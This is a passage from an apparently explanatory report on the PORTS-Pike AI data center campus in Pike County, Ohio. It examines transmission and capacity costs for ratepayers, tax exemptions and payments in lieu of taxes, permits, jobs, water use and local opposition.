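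SB Energy's promise is meant to prevent this, but AEP Ohio and OpenAI describe it differently. AEP Ohio wrote that SB Energy was committed to paying for "the $4.2 billion in new transmission investments". In August, OpenAI wrote that SB Energy would pay "the full cost" of the upgrades and lines the data center needs. If the work ran 25% over budget, SB Energy would clearly owe the extra cost of about $1 billion under OpenAI's wording, but could dispute it under AEP Ohio's.

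The risk to other customers also depends on when SB Energy pays. They face little risk if it pays AEP Ohio before or during construction. If AEP Ohio pays first and recovers the money from SB Energy over several decades, the promise holds only if SB Energy can keep paying. At the end of September, SB Energy's unrestricted cash was less than a quarter of $4.2 billion. In March, AEP Ohio left the "cost-recovery approach" to later regulatory filings. The Energy Department's fact sheet describes a dedicated rate for the project, which suggests payment over time.

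If AEP Ohio recovered a hypothetical 12% of its investment each year to cover financing, depreciation, taxes and upkeep, the lines would cost about $500 million a year at first. That is less than 3% of the estimated rent for the full campus, so SB Energy and OpenAI could easily pay it if the campus were full. If AEP Ohio's 1.5 million customers had to pay it instead, they would pay an average of about $28 a month each. Households would pay less than the average because large businesses use much more power.

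PJM plans to study the campus under its "state agreement approach", Howland reported in October. This approach lets a state propose a transmission project for PJM's regional plan if the state "agrees to assume the cost", according to PJM's *The State Agreement Approach* (2025). This should protect customers in other states, because PJM normally spreads part of the cost of its highest-voltage lines across the whole region. To protect Ohioans too, Ohio would still need a binding way to pass the cost on to SB Energy.

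Upgrades elsewhere on the grid are a bigger gap. Adding 10 gigawatts of demand can overload equipment far from Piketon, and it can be hard to prove which customer caused the problem. In July, consumer advocates from five states complained that a FERC order on large electricity users in PJM failed to settle who pays for such upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). OpenAI's promise covers upgrades "needed to serve the data center", so SB Energy could dispute the less obvious ones.

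Smaller local lines also get less scrutiny. In August, the Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state agency that represents households, asked FERC to rule on its three-year-old complaint about them. The agency said that AEP, FirstEnergy and other Ohio utilities had planned more than $4.3 billion of local transmission without adequate oversight since it filed the complaint (Howland, 2026, *Ohio ratepayer advocate urges FERC to resolve 3-year-old local transmission complaint*). That total is separate from the PORTS-Pike plan, which costs a similar amount.

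The energy department also calls the new lines an investment "to benefit all ratepayers in the region". The lines may well strengthen the grid. But federal regulators generally expect customers who benefit from a line to help pay for it, so AEP could later use the same claim to argue that other customers should share the cost.

### How forecasts can shift costs

AEP Ohio's customers were already paying more for transmission before the company had built any of these lines. On April 1, 2026, a charge for transmission-related costs raised the average household bill by about $7.90 a month, according to Graphic Media Alliance's *AEP Ohio Customers to Face Higher Electric Bills Starting April 1* (2026).

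AEP Ohio divides such costs among groups of customers partly based on forecasts of how much power each group will use. In March, the utilities commission's staff found that AEP Ohio had overstated growth in several business groups and counted some data center demand more than once, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Utility Spin Is Cheap* (2026). By the end of July, AEP Ohio had cut the disputed forecasts by as much as 33%, the association reported in *AEP Slashes Forecasts After OMA Challenge* (2026).

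The association lobbies for manufacturers, who would have paid more under the original forecasts, but AEP Ohio's acceptance of the lower numbers supports the association's complaint. PORTS-Pike could lead to a much larger overestimate of demand, because it accounts for about an eighth of AEP's 84 gigawatts of contracted large loads and nobody knows how many of its 17 buildings will open.

### Capacity prices

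PJM pays power plants to be available when demand is highest, in addition to what they earn from selling electricity. It sets the price of this capacity in auctions held before the year it is needed, and customers pay for it through their bills. A large new data center can raise other customers' bills even if it pays for all its own power and lines, because the extra demand pushes up the capacity price for everyone.

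PJM has limited the price to $175–$325 per megawatt-day for the delivery years 2026–27 and 2027–28, according to Mondaq's *Energy and Utility Insights*. For a home that uses 3 kilowatts at peak times, that is about $16 to $30 a month. PJM's delivery years end in May, so the limits would expire in May 2028, around when the first Ohio buildings are due to open. In January 2026, the Trump administration and 13 governors proposed extending the limits for two years, according to Advanced Energy United, a clean energy trade group. Even the extended limits would end before SB Energy finished most of the campus.

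The campus's own gas plants are the main protection against higher capacity prices, but they may not be quite enough. PJM counts only part of a plant's capacity, because plants sometimes fail when the grid needs them. If it counted 80%, the planned 10.2 gigawatts would provide about 8.2 gigawatts of dependable capacity for a campus using 9.6. The remaining 1.4 gigawatts or so, along with a reserve, would have to come from other plants.

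The timing is probably a bigger problem, because some of the buildings are likely to open before the new plants. If the extra demand raised the capacity price by a hypothetical $10 per megawatt-day, the home in the example would pay about 90 cents more a month. Across the roughly 145 gigawatts of capacity that PJM buys, the total would be about $530 million a year, more than the lines would cost in the earlier example. SB Energy's promise would not require the company to cover that cost.

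PJM wanted to deal with this by cutting off large users that hadn't brought enough new generation before other customers in a shortage. FERC rejected most of that plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). The Ohio Consumers' Counsel had filed a protest in September against what seems to have been the same plan.

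SB Energy has promised to reduce the campus's power use temporarily in emergencies, which could have much the same effect in Ohio. If that promise were binding, PJM might need to buy less capacity for the campus. FERC's reasoning also suggests that Ohio could impose such a rule itself. PJM has also proposed an emergency auction in which utilities could secure capacity for data centers, according to Canary Media. Whether the auction would protect households depends on who pays for the capacity.

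### Electricity and gas prices

Ohio has blocked one way the campus could raise electricity prices. Customers in the state can choose their own electricity supplier, and AEP Ohio buys power at auction for those who don't. If a huge data center suddenly joined that group, it could raise the auction price for everyone else. On August 5, 2026, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO, 2026) ordered data centers to give 180 days' notice before joining. AEP Ohio must buy their power separately and charge them the full cost.

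The campus can still affect wholesale prices under that order. When it uses more power than its plants produce, more expensive plants elsewhere have to run, and everyone buying at the market price pays more. When its plants produce a surplus, prices should fall. The campus could raise or lower prices overall, but it would probably raise them in the early years if the data center buildings open before the plants.

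The plants would also compete with other users for gas. If their demand raised the gas price by 25 cents per million Btu, power would cost about $1.60 more per megawatt-hour where an efficient gas plant sets the electricity price. A home using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would then pay about $1.50 more each month for electricity. If it also burned 60 million Btu of gas a year for heating, it would pay another $15 a year. New wells and pipelines could reduce the increase over time. AEP Ohio's tariff and PJM's rules don't protect customers from higher gas prices.

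### If the tenant leaves

AEP Ohio couldn't move the power lines if OpenAI left. If SB Energy were paying for the lines over time and stopped, AEP Ohio would probably ask regulators to let it charge other customers for the unpaid cost.

To reduce this risk, the PUCO (2025) ordered AEP Ohio on July 9, 2025 to introduce a data center tariff, citing the danger that other customers would have to pay for "underused investments". Large data centers must pay for at least 85% of the energy they contract for, even if they use less, according to Yahoo Finance's *PUCO Adopts AEP Ohio Data Center Proposal to Protect Consumers*. This minimum applies for up to 12 years, including up to four years while a data center builds up its demand. A transmission line lasts for decades, so AEP could still have much of its cost left to recover when the minimum ends. The dedicated rate for PORTS-Pike could be stricter,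 but it could also replace some of these terms.

The commission adopted the tariff proposal supported by AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the consumers' counsel and Walmart over one backed by Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the Ohio Manufacturers' Association. The association's expert testified that AEP's version could "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers", according to the association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025). The association also pointed out that minimum payments were raising AEP's revenue. AEP therefore benefits from the tariff, but data centers make those payments, so the higher revenue isn't evidence that households lose.

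The Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel supported the tariff but still warns that data centers could raise bills for all Ohioans. The office's *The Cost of Your Cloud* describes two bills that Ohio lawmakers were considering in April 2026. One would set minimum requirements for data center customers, and the other would require the commission's approval for large connections.

A minimum payment is worth little if the company that owes it is insolvent. At PORTS-Pike, the landlord's affiliate that buys the electricity depends on OpenAI's rent. Nvidia's guarantee could help because it includes power and transmission costs as well as the buildings. If Nvidia took over a lease or SB Energy found a new tenant, the payments for the lines could continue.

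Nvidia made its guarantee to the landlord, so AEP Ohio probably couldn't claim money under it. The guarantee also covers only nine of the 17 buildings. If the $4.2 billion transmission cost were divided among the buildings in proportion to their computing load, about $2 billion would be attributed to buildings with no guarantee.

AEP Ohio also has to spend much of the money before most of the leases start and Nvidia's guarantees take effect. If OpenAI failed in 2028, AEP Ohio could be left with half-built lines and a customer that couldn't pay for them. Ohio's regulators could remove most of that risk by requiring SB Energy to pay for each stage of the lines before AEP Ohio builds it, or to provide a bank guarantee for the unpaid cost.

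## Land, permits, taxes and local benefits in Pike County

In late November 2026, SB Energy was allowed to grade some land for PORTS-Pike, but it was still waiting for permission to fill streams and wetlands on its main building site. Pike County's commissioners had approved the outline of a deal worth $3 billion to $4 billion to local bodies, but no one had signed a binding agreement. Most of the promises about jobs, grants and water come from company announcements.

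### Federal and private land

In April, the Department of Energy's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026) described the campus as being on leased federal land. The lease then covered about 189 acres, or 5% of the federal site, according to the department's *CX-270956* (2026). The lease is in phases, so the campus may get more federal land later.

SB Energy expects a "substantial majority" of the 17 buildings to stand on private land next to the old plant, according to its prospectus, which Salley quotes. The private parcels are mostly farmland to the north and east. *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026) reported that in June SB Energy had options to buy them.

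Building on private land lets SB Energy start without waiting for the federal cleanup. According to Forster, SB Energy would owe no property tax on the plant site, because the federal government owns the land. On private land, it would owe the full tax unless local officials agreed to an exemption.

### What the enrichment plant left behind

Enrichment left radioactive and other contamination, and the cleanup will probably continue into the 2030s. In June, Forster could not establish how much of the federal site was ready for data centers. The Energy Department's April document concerns an environmental site assessment, a check for existing contamination, of the 189 acres. Companies usually want one before they build, partly to avoid being blamed later for contamination that was already there.

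A SoftBank spokeswoman told The Post, a student newspaper in Athens, Ohio, that SB Energy would pay for "accelerated cleanup and remediation at the site". That could benefit people who live nearby, but how much depends on how much land is cleaned up. SB Energy has much less reason to clean up the rest of the site than the parcels it wants to build on.

Moving to private land may not avoid the contamination entirely. One critic told The Post that chemicals and radioactive particles had entered Little Beaver Creek, which flows into Big Beaver Creek and then the Scioto River. SB Energy's *Application for Section 401 Water Quality Certification* (2026) puts part of its private site in the watershed of those two creeks. This doesn't show that the building site is contaminated, because a watershed is much larger than a creek. The application's list of attachments includes ecological surveys and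 wetland assessments, but no tests of soil or stream sediment for contamination. If SB Energy has done such tests, the best way to answer its neighbors would be to publish the results.

### Which permits the buildings need

SB Energy needs permission to fill or disturb streams and wetlands. If federal law protects them, the company needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers under Section 404 of the Clean Water Act. The Ohio Environmental Protection Agency (Ohio EPA) must also certify, under Section 401, that the work will meet state water standards. Ohio has a separate permit for wetlands that fall outside federal protection because they have no connection to other waters.

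| Permission | Who decides | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filling federally protected streams and wetlands | Army Corps of Engineers | Pending, expected by January 29, 2027 |
| Section 401 water quality certification | Ohio EPA | Pending, comments closed November 12 |
| Isolated wetland permit | Ohio EPA | Pending, comments closed November 12 |
| Managing stormwater during construction | Ohio EPA | Approved for at least part of the site |

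SB Energy applied to the Corps on May 27 and to Ohio EPA the next day. Its state application described a complex on 1,016 acres and included two possible layouts. One has clusters of smaller buildings and would avoid every stream and wetland, while the other has fewer clusters of much larger buildings and would affect some of them. SB Energy had no preference between the two and planned to settle the layout during the permit process.

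By October, the plans would affect 14 streams and 18 wetlands, according to *Ohio EPA to take public comment Nov. 4 on PORTS wetland permits* (Salley, 2026). The company was seeking a Level 2 isolated wetland permit, while the May form had listed Level 1, which is for smaller impacts. If both concern the same land, the expected damage to isolated wetlands had grown. Ohio EPA took comments at a meeting in Waverly, the county seat, on November 4.

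The federal review is under FAST-41, a program that coordinates agencies' work on large projects and publishes their deadlines. The Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026) lists two of the four federal processes as complete. The two with extended deadlines are the Corps' environmental assessment and permit decision, so the completed ones probably concern wildlife and historic sites. SB Energy warned in its *FAST 41 Initiation Notice* that protected bats might live on the land.

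These permits cover only part of the campus. Buildings on the federal site will need a review by the Energy Department, and the gas plants need separate air and siting permits.

### Why the project area shrank

Forster (2026) reported on November 17, in *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*, that SB Energy had cut the area in its state application from more than 1,000 acres to less than 500. In late September, the federal Permitting Council extended the Corps' deadlines after SB Energy redrew the project's boundaries to avoid a cultural site. The council said the change had greatly reduced the impact on sensitive cultural resources.

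SB Energy did not answer Forster's questions about the site, but said it had removed the parcels for several reasons, including to keep the development in one piece. The Scioto valley has many ancient Native American earthworks, but neither the company nor the Corps has said whether this site is one of them.

SB Energy told Forster that it still plans 10 gigawatts and that "not all projects are in this permit application." It will need other land for many of the buildings. State filings from the fall describe six buildings near Bobo Road, the address on the May application. If those six are the ones on the remaining land, each takes up about 80 acres, and 17 buildings would need roughly 1,400 acres. At that size, only two would fit on the 189 federal acres. SB Energy's notice to the Permitting Council covered 2,700 private acres, so the company may well have enough land, but it would have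 to get permits for much of it.

The delay to the federal permit also limits the work SB Energy can do. In August it planned to start construction in October. By mid-November it was beginning to grade a limited area away from waterways, under permits it already had. It still expected to start building the first 800 megawatts before the end of the year, but could do so only on land that doesn't need the Corps' permit.

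### What the county has proposed

On November 18, Pike County's three commissioners approved a five-page term sheet for an agreement with SB Energy. Each data center building would be fully exempt from real property tax for 15 years. In exchange, SB Energy would pay local bodies $5.41 million a year for each building, as payments in lieu of taxes, according to Pike County.

Seventeen buildings would bring in $92 million a year, or $1.38 billion over 15 years. SB Energy would also make $120 million in early payments: $10 million within five business days of signing, $40 million in September 2027, $50 million in September 2028 and $20 million in September 2029. The total reaches $1.5 billion only if these are added to the annual payments, although the county calls them "accelerated", which suggests an advance on later ones.

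If SB Energy builds fewer than 17 buildings, it owes the annual payments only for the ones it builds. It owes the $120 million even if none of them opens.

| Buildings | Annual payments over 15 years | Total with early payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $120 million |
| 4 | $325 million | $445 million |
| 9 | $731 million | $851 million |
| 17 | $1.38 billion | $1.5 billion |

If OpenAI fails, SB Energy could claim that it owes nothing for a finished building with no tenant. The payment schedule applies to each "operational" building, while the conditions refer to buildings "actually built", and a building without a tenant is arguably not operational.

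Payments in lieu of taxes make up less than half of the public benefits package, which Buckeye Country 105.5's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026) puts at about $3 billion to $4 billion.

| Part of the package | Amount | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Payments in lieu of taxes | $1.5 billion | SB Energy building all 17 buildings |
| Upfront capital | $300 million | A sales tax exemption for construction materials, and financing for buildings 1, 3 and 5 |
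| Local sales tax guarantee | $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion | Terms still under discussion |
| Project Coordination Fund | Up to $6 million | Local bodies' extra costs from the project |
| Annual payments to the Pike 2040 Community Foundation | Not set | SB Energy has not agreed to any |

The sales tax guarantee is the largest and least certain part. If Ohio exempts SB Energy's campus from sales tax, SB Energy would still pay the county part of the tax revenue the county would have received. The county is probably right to press for this, because the chips cost much more than the buildings. One percent of the estimated $300 billion to $376 billion for the first set of chips and servers would be $3 billion to $3.8 billion, more than SB Energy would pay under the guarantee in 15 years.

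SB Energy would owe the $300 million of upfront capital only if a new county port authority exempted the company's construction materials from sales tax. If materials made up a third of the estimated $157 billion building cost, each percentage point of sales tax waived would mean about $520 million in lost revenue, though much of Ohio's sales tax goes to the state rather than the county.

Neither side had signed a final agreement by the public meeting on November 24. *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* (Salley, 2026) reported that the county's lawyer had told the commissioners no money would arrive until both sides signed. The term sheet describes its terms as "proposed by Pike County officials", so SB Energy could still reject or change them.

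### How much tax would the county give up?

The county's term sheet includes no estimate of the tax the county would forgo, and the amount depends on how officials would value the buildings. Ohio taxes real estate but not most business equipment, and much of a data center's cost is cooling and electrical equipment.

If property tax were a hypothetical 1.5% of market value a year, SB Energy's payment of $5.41 million would equal the normal tax on a building worth about $360 million, which is 4% of the estimated $9.3 billion average cost of a building. If officials counted a quarter of that average cost as real estate, the tax would be about $35 million a year for each building, more than six times the payment. Over 15 years and 17 buildings, the tax would total about $8.9 billion, so the county and its schools would give up roughly $7 billion. This assumes that the buildings keep their value,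 which they may not.

The true loss is probably smaller. Ohio gives less aid to school districts with more taxable property, so schools would not keep all of the extra tax. Without an exemption, SB Energy might also have built less in Pike County or put more buildings on the federal site, where Forster reports that it would owe no property tax. The county might not otherwise get the payments for those buildings.

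Still, the county seems to have room to ask for more. The payment is about 0.5% of the estimated $1.15 billion in yearly rent on an average building, and the site already has power lines, so even a much larger payment would be unlikely to drive SB Energy away. The published schedule also has no increase for inflation, so at 3% a year the fifteenth payment would buy about a third less than the first.

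The exemption lasts 15 years and each OpenAI lease lasts 20, so local bodies could collect ordinary property tax for the last five years. The exemption doesn't cover the power plants or outside transmission lines. Those could bring in a lot of tax, although a company controlled by the federal government may not have to pay tax on the gas plants.

### Jobs

OpenAI expects the project to create 35,000 construction jobs over six years and 2,500 permanent ones. The companies have not explained why the construction figure is so much higher than the Department of Energy's March estimate of 10,000. OpenAI's figure may include workers on the power plants and power lines.

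The figure of 35,000 workers is plausible if construction stays on schedule. SB Energy's data center spending in Ohio would average about $26 billion a year. At a hypothetical $120,000 per worker, 35,000 workers would cost $4.2 billion, about 16% of that. But OpenAI doesn't say whether 35,000 people would work there at the same time. If it means 35,000 years of work over six years, the average workforce would be only about 5,800. The county's lawyer, John Oberle, spoke in November of 25,000 to 30,000 construction workers "in this community", which suggests that OpenAI means 35,000 people at once.

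The permanent jobs matter more to the county in the long run. SB Energy estimates an average salary of about $110,000, so 2,500 jobs would bring a total payroll of $275 million a year, three times the payments in lieu of taxes. Pike County has about 27,000 residents, so the jobs would equal roughly one for every 11 of them, though only about 150 per building. The county would gain much less if the workers commuted from elsewhere.

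OpenAI and SB Energy have promised to "prioritize" local workers, but their promise includes no target. A recruitment center for employers at the site opened in May, according to PORTSfuture's *PORTS Recruitment and Career Center Ribbon Cutting* (2026). It should help residents find out about jobs, but it can't require contractors to hire them.

### Community funds and student credits

SB Energy and OpenAI have each promised $40 million for the community. The combined $80 million equals about a day and a half of rent for the full campus. OpenAI says residents' priorities will shape how it spends its half, and lists possible uses such as schools, health care, housing and small businesses.

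OpenAI also offered Ohio college students up to $84 million in credits for Codex, its tool for writing software. About 844,000 students could each get $100 during the 2026–27 academic year. OpenAI counts these credits and the two community funds together as "more than $160 million in benefits for Pike County and Ohio residents", so over half of that total is access to its own product. If students were spread across the state like the rest of the population, those in Pike County would get about $190,000 in credits. The benefit will be smaller if some students don't use their credits, and the credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value.

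| Promise | Where it comes from | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 construction jobs | OpenAI's announcement | No, it is a forecast |
| 2,500 permanent jobs at about $110,000 | SB Energy's estimate in the term sheet | No |
| SB Energy's $40 million fund | What OpenAI calls an "existing" community agreement | Possibly, depending on its terms |
| OpenAI's $40 million fund | OpenAI's announcement | No public contract |
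| Codex credits | OpenAI's offer to students | Only under the offer's terms |
| Payments in lieu of taxes | The county's term sheet | Not until both sides sign |

OpenAI plans an "Ohio Community Compact" that would turn its principles into specific public measures. It has also promised a yearly report on hiring, water, energy and community spending. The reports would make broken promises easier to spot, but residents couldn't enforce the promises unless a contract gave them or the county that right.

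### Water

OpenAI has promised to cool the servers with a closed loop instead of evaporating water in cooling towers, as many data centers do. Liquid picks up heat from the servers and carries it outside, where fans blow air across the pipes, as in a car radiator. The same liquid then returns to the servers.

Removing 8 gigawatts of heat by evaporation would take about 75 million gallons of water a day. OpenAI expects the closed loop, once SB Energy has filled it, to use only about as much water as an office building with the same number of people. If each worker used 15 gallons a day, 2,500 workers would use less than 40,000 gallons a day. However, the closed loop's fans and chillers use more electricity than evaporative cooling, especially in hot weather.

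OpenAI also says that the data center will use much less water than the enrichment plant did, but that could still be a lot of water. The old plant drew 2,100 megawatts at its peak, nearly all of which became heat. Removing that heat by evaporation would take about 20 million gallons of water a day.

The initial fill could still be large. OpenAI has said it will publish the expected water use only after SB Energy finishes the design. It hopes to use the Energy Department's existing water system and has promised to fund new infrastructure.

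More importantly, these promises cover the data center but not the gas plants. An efficient gas plant with cooling towers typically consumes about 200 gallons of water per megawatt-hour. Running 9.2 gigawatts of such plants at 85% of full output would consume about 38 million gallons a day, roughly a thousand times the office-style use at the data center. The developers could cool the plants with air instead, at a higher cost.

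The campus's wastewater discharges will get their own review because Ohio EPA dropped a proposed general permit for data centers across the state in July. The agency cited public opposition and decided to consider each project individually, according to The Vindicator's *Ohio EPA rejects blanket wastewater permit for all data centers* (2026).

### Supporters and opponents

Supporters see the campus as a replacement for the jobs that southern Ohio lost when the enrichment plant closed. *What the PORTSfuture holds* (Sabin, 2023) describes how the plant had employed thousands of people over several decades. In comments that SB Energy published, Senator Bernie Moreno said the area was "finally getting a development" after 40 years of promises. State Senator Shane Wilkin called the campus the most significant economic development in southern Ohio's modern history.

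In saying "finally," Moreno overlooks other projects at the site. In January, the Energy Department awarded Centrus $900 million to expand uranium enrichment there, according to Ohio University's *PORTSfuture groundwork continues to pay off with job growth at Pike County* (2026). But PORTS-Pike is far larger than any other project on offer.

North America's Building Trades Unions signed a memorandum of understanding with the project's developer, and OpenAI plans to work with Ohio's construction unions too. In such memorandums, the parties usually state their intentions and leave the details to later labor agreements.

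Residents filled the room at the county's public meeting on November 24. They talked about contaminated land, relatives who had died of cancer, letters from land buyers, water, noise and their homes (Salley, 2026, *Do our lives not matter?*). The recording of the meeting came from Vina Colley, an activist who has campaigned over the plant's contamination for more than 40 years.

Oberle had opened the county's presentation that evening by saying that "nothing has been decided" and that the county wanted comments. He conceded there would be "some disruption", which is an understatement, since the 25,000 to 30,000 construction workers he expected would need housing, roads and emergency services in a county of about 27,000 people. The term sheet includes commitments on infrastructure and quality of life, but they are no more binding than the rest of it. The fund for local bodies' extra costs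 is capped at $6 million, or $200 to $240 per worker.

Another complaint is that the county moved too fast. Negotiators finished the term sheet at 1:30 a.m. on November 18, and the commissioners approved it that day, at the first meeting where they saw the whole document. The presiding commissioner argued that this showed openness, because the board had not been holding the document back from the public, but that does not address the complaint about speed. The vote did little harm, since it was not binding and the public meeting came six days later, but the commissioners should take much longer over the final agreement.

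Oberle also pointed to 25 open houses and more than 28,000 postcards, which he said went to every home in the community. That is more postcards than the county has people, so the company must have sent several rounds or included neighboring areas. Even so, the project is hard to follow because the applications come from companies with different names and describe different acreages and numbers of buildings. In Buckeye Country 105.5's *Public Meeting(s) on Part of Massive Data Center Planned for Pike County* (2026), a local reporter who tried to sort out the plans before a hearing could see why anyone would be "confused and bewildered".

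Some of the opposition comes from outside the county. On November 9, the city council in Athens, Ohio, discussed formally intervening in the state's review of the first gas plant (Di Giovanni, 2026, *Athens council to address Piketon data center*). The Ohio Power Siting Board has scheduled a public hearing on that plant for December 10 at Piketon High School.
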